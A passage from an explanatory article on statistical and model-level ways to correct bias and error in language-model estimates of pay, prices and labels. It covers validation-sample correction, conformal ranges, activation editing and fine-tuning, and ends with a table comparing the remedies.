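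That answer is right but much less precise. With 200 people checked in each group and errors with a standard deviation of $12,000, the 95% interval would run from about −$400 to $4,400. Because this interval includes zero, an analyst would have to check more people to rule out the possibility that the programme had no effect.

Ludwig and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained people had already sorted by topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, had OpenAI models label all of them, and treated the human labels as known for only 250. Most regressions on the uncorrected model labels were substantially biased. The corrected regressions were close to unbiased, and their 95% intervals had roughly the right coverage. On average, they were also more accurate than regressions on the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 human labels.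 Topic labels are simpler than wages, so 125 may not be enough for correcting wage estimates.

The method also makes it harder for an analyst to get a preferred result by choosing a particular model or prompt. When Ludwig and colleagues labelled financial headlines using five models and nine prompts, the estimated link between the labels and share returns changed in size and sometimes in direction. With a validation sample, every combination of model and prompt gives an estimate of the same true quantity.

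Hullman and colleagues make a similar distinction. Better prompts and fine-tuning may make a model's responses more humanlike, but only statistical correction with human data comes with a guarantee, and that guarantee depends on the correction method's assumptions.

### Correcting simulated shoppers

Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at Amazon, tested a more ambitious correction. They used data from a survey in which people chose between four online stores with different delivery terms and one physical store. They wanted to estimate how much each delivery feature affects people's choices.

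For one test product, the researchers kept the answers of 10% of respondents and had a language model answer for the other 90%. They then trained a logistic regression on the 10% to predict a person's choice from the options and the model's choice, and used its predictions for everyone else. To score each method, they compared its estimates with those from all the human answers. These are the changes in mean absolute percentage error, presumably in percentage points, relative to using the 10% alone:

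| Choices used | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Language model's, uncorrected | +0.11 |
| 10% human and 90% language model's, uncorrected | −8.42 |
| Corrected, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −16.63 |
| Corrected, from a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | −16.52 |

Correction lowered the error by about 16.5 points. Simply pooling human and simulated answers achieved half that reduction, although the simulated answers alone were slightly worse than the small human sample. The comparison covered only one product, so luck may have played a part. It also did not test a correction based on the options alone, so it is unclear how much the language model's choices contributed.

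The delivery experiment described earlier was a harder test because the researchers had only regional totals. They fitted the correction on 10% of regions and predicted the rest. One version estimated a fall in same-day delivery of 0.65 percentage points (±0.10), close to the national result of 0.60 (±0.08). Another version, fitted on the same regions, gave 0.39 (±0.09), a range that excludes the national result. Human data from those regions alone gave 0.57, closer than either version but with a much wider margin (±0.27).

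The two versions could disagree so much because this method replaces missing answers with predictions but does not then measure and subtract the errors in those predictions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals do not account for the possibility that the correction has the wrong form. Old data also caused problems. Shoppers' behaviour changed after the first week of the experiment, so corrections fitted on that week gave a fall of only about 0.4 points.

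### Ranges that keep their promise

A user who needs one house price rather than an average wants a range that can be trusted. Conformal prediction widens a model's ranges until they reach the promised coverage on known cases. For each known case, the analyst calculates how far the true value lies outside the model's range:

miss = the larger of (lower end − true value) and (true value − upper end)

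A miss is negative if the known value lies inside the range. With n known cases and a target of 90%, the analyst sorts the misses from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. The analyst then extends both ends of every new range by that amount. With 200 known sale prices, this is the 181st miss. If it is $60,000, a range of $450,000 to $480,000 becomes $390,000 to $540,000.

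If a new house comes from the same population as the 200, its miss is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 201 misses. The chance that it falls among the lowest 181 is 181/201, or just over 90%. This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model's ranges will be very wide.

In the study of four housing markets, LightGBM's ranges used known prices in this way, which is why their coverage was much better than the language models'. An analyst could widen a language model's ranges by the same procedure, which requires only the ranges and some known prices.

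The guarantee fails when new cases differ from the known ones, for instance after prices have risen. It can also fail when someone uses the model's estimates to choose cases. An investor who bids only on houses that the model values far above the asking price is picking the houses whose estimates are most likely to be too high.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average across all cases. If three quarters of the houses are in cities, coverage of 95% there and 75% in the countryside still averages 90%. Setting the width separately for each group solves this if each group has enough known prices.

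Correcting the average error before setting a range also makes the range narrower. Suppose estimates are $40,000 too low on average and the errors have a standard deviation of $10,000. A 90% range centred on the raw estimate must extend about $53,000 in each direction. After the analyst adds $40,000 to every estimate, about $16,000 in each direction is enough.

### Changes inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over prompts about two groups, such as men and women. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with gender. They then moved the activations for every new prompt to the midpoint between the groups:

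edited activations = v + (b − v·u) × u

Here v is the original list, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v·u is the model's position along it, and b is the midpoint.

This correction reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when the only hint of a candidate's race was their college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two models and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model cannot use it.

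*Fair on the Surface* (2026) reported the opposite result after suppressing a gender direction in two Qwen models that make recommendations. The internal signal shrank by a factor of three to eight, but the bias in the output rose in every condition tested. The editing method may matter, since Karvonen and Marks found that deleting a direction outright, instead of moving activations to the midpoint, badly damaged some models. Anyone who edits a model therefore needs to test its answers as well as its activations.

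Neither experiment tested salary estimates. If an edit worked on them, the estimates for women and men would be the same, but they could still be wrong.

Fine-tuning can in principle change both the gap and the level. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to combine words about assertiveness, stereotypically used for men, with words about warmth, stereotypically used for women. Training on 750 examples that each contained both kinds of word worked, but training on preferences between answers did not. The closest work on pay is *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), which trains small, specialised models to predict salaries with less gender bias. No one seems to have published a test of fine-tuning against pay gaps in a general chatbot. There is also reason for caution, because in the household forecasts described earlier, fine-tuning helped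 on familiar tasks but left the models less accurate than a forecast of no change on new policies.

### The remedies compared

A jobseeker can use only the first four remedies in this table. The others require known cases or access to the model.

| Remedy | Needs | Can remove | Leaves | Tested on pay or prices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging repeated answers | More queries | Random error | Level error and gaps | Yes, with little benefit in leading models |
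| Instruction | One sentence | Part of a gap | Level error | Yes, with mixed results |
| Deleting a detail | Control of the prompt | The gap due to that detail | Other clues, level error | Partly |
| Published figure | A figure for the right job, place and date | Most level error and gaps | Any error or unfairness in the figure | Yes |
| One overall correction | A random validation sample | Error in the average | Group gaps, individual errors | No, but on bill topics |
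| Correction by group | A larger validation sample | Errors in group averages | Individual errors | No, but on bill topics |
| Conformal ranges | Known cases | Ranges that are too narrow | Wrong central estimates, uneven coverage | Yes, with conventional software |
| Editing activations | Access to internals | Gaps | Level error | No |
| Fine-tuning | Access to training, good examples | Errors the examples cover | Errors on unfamiliar tasks | Barely |
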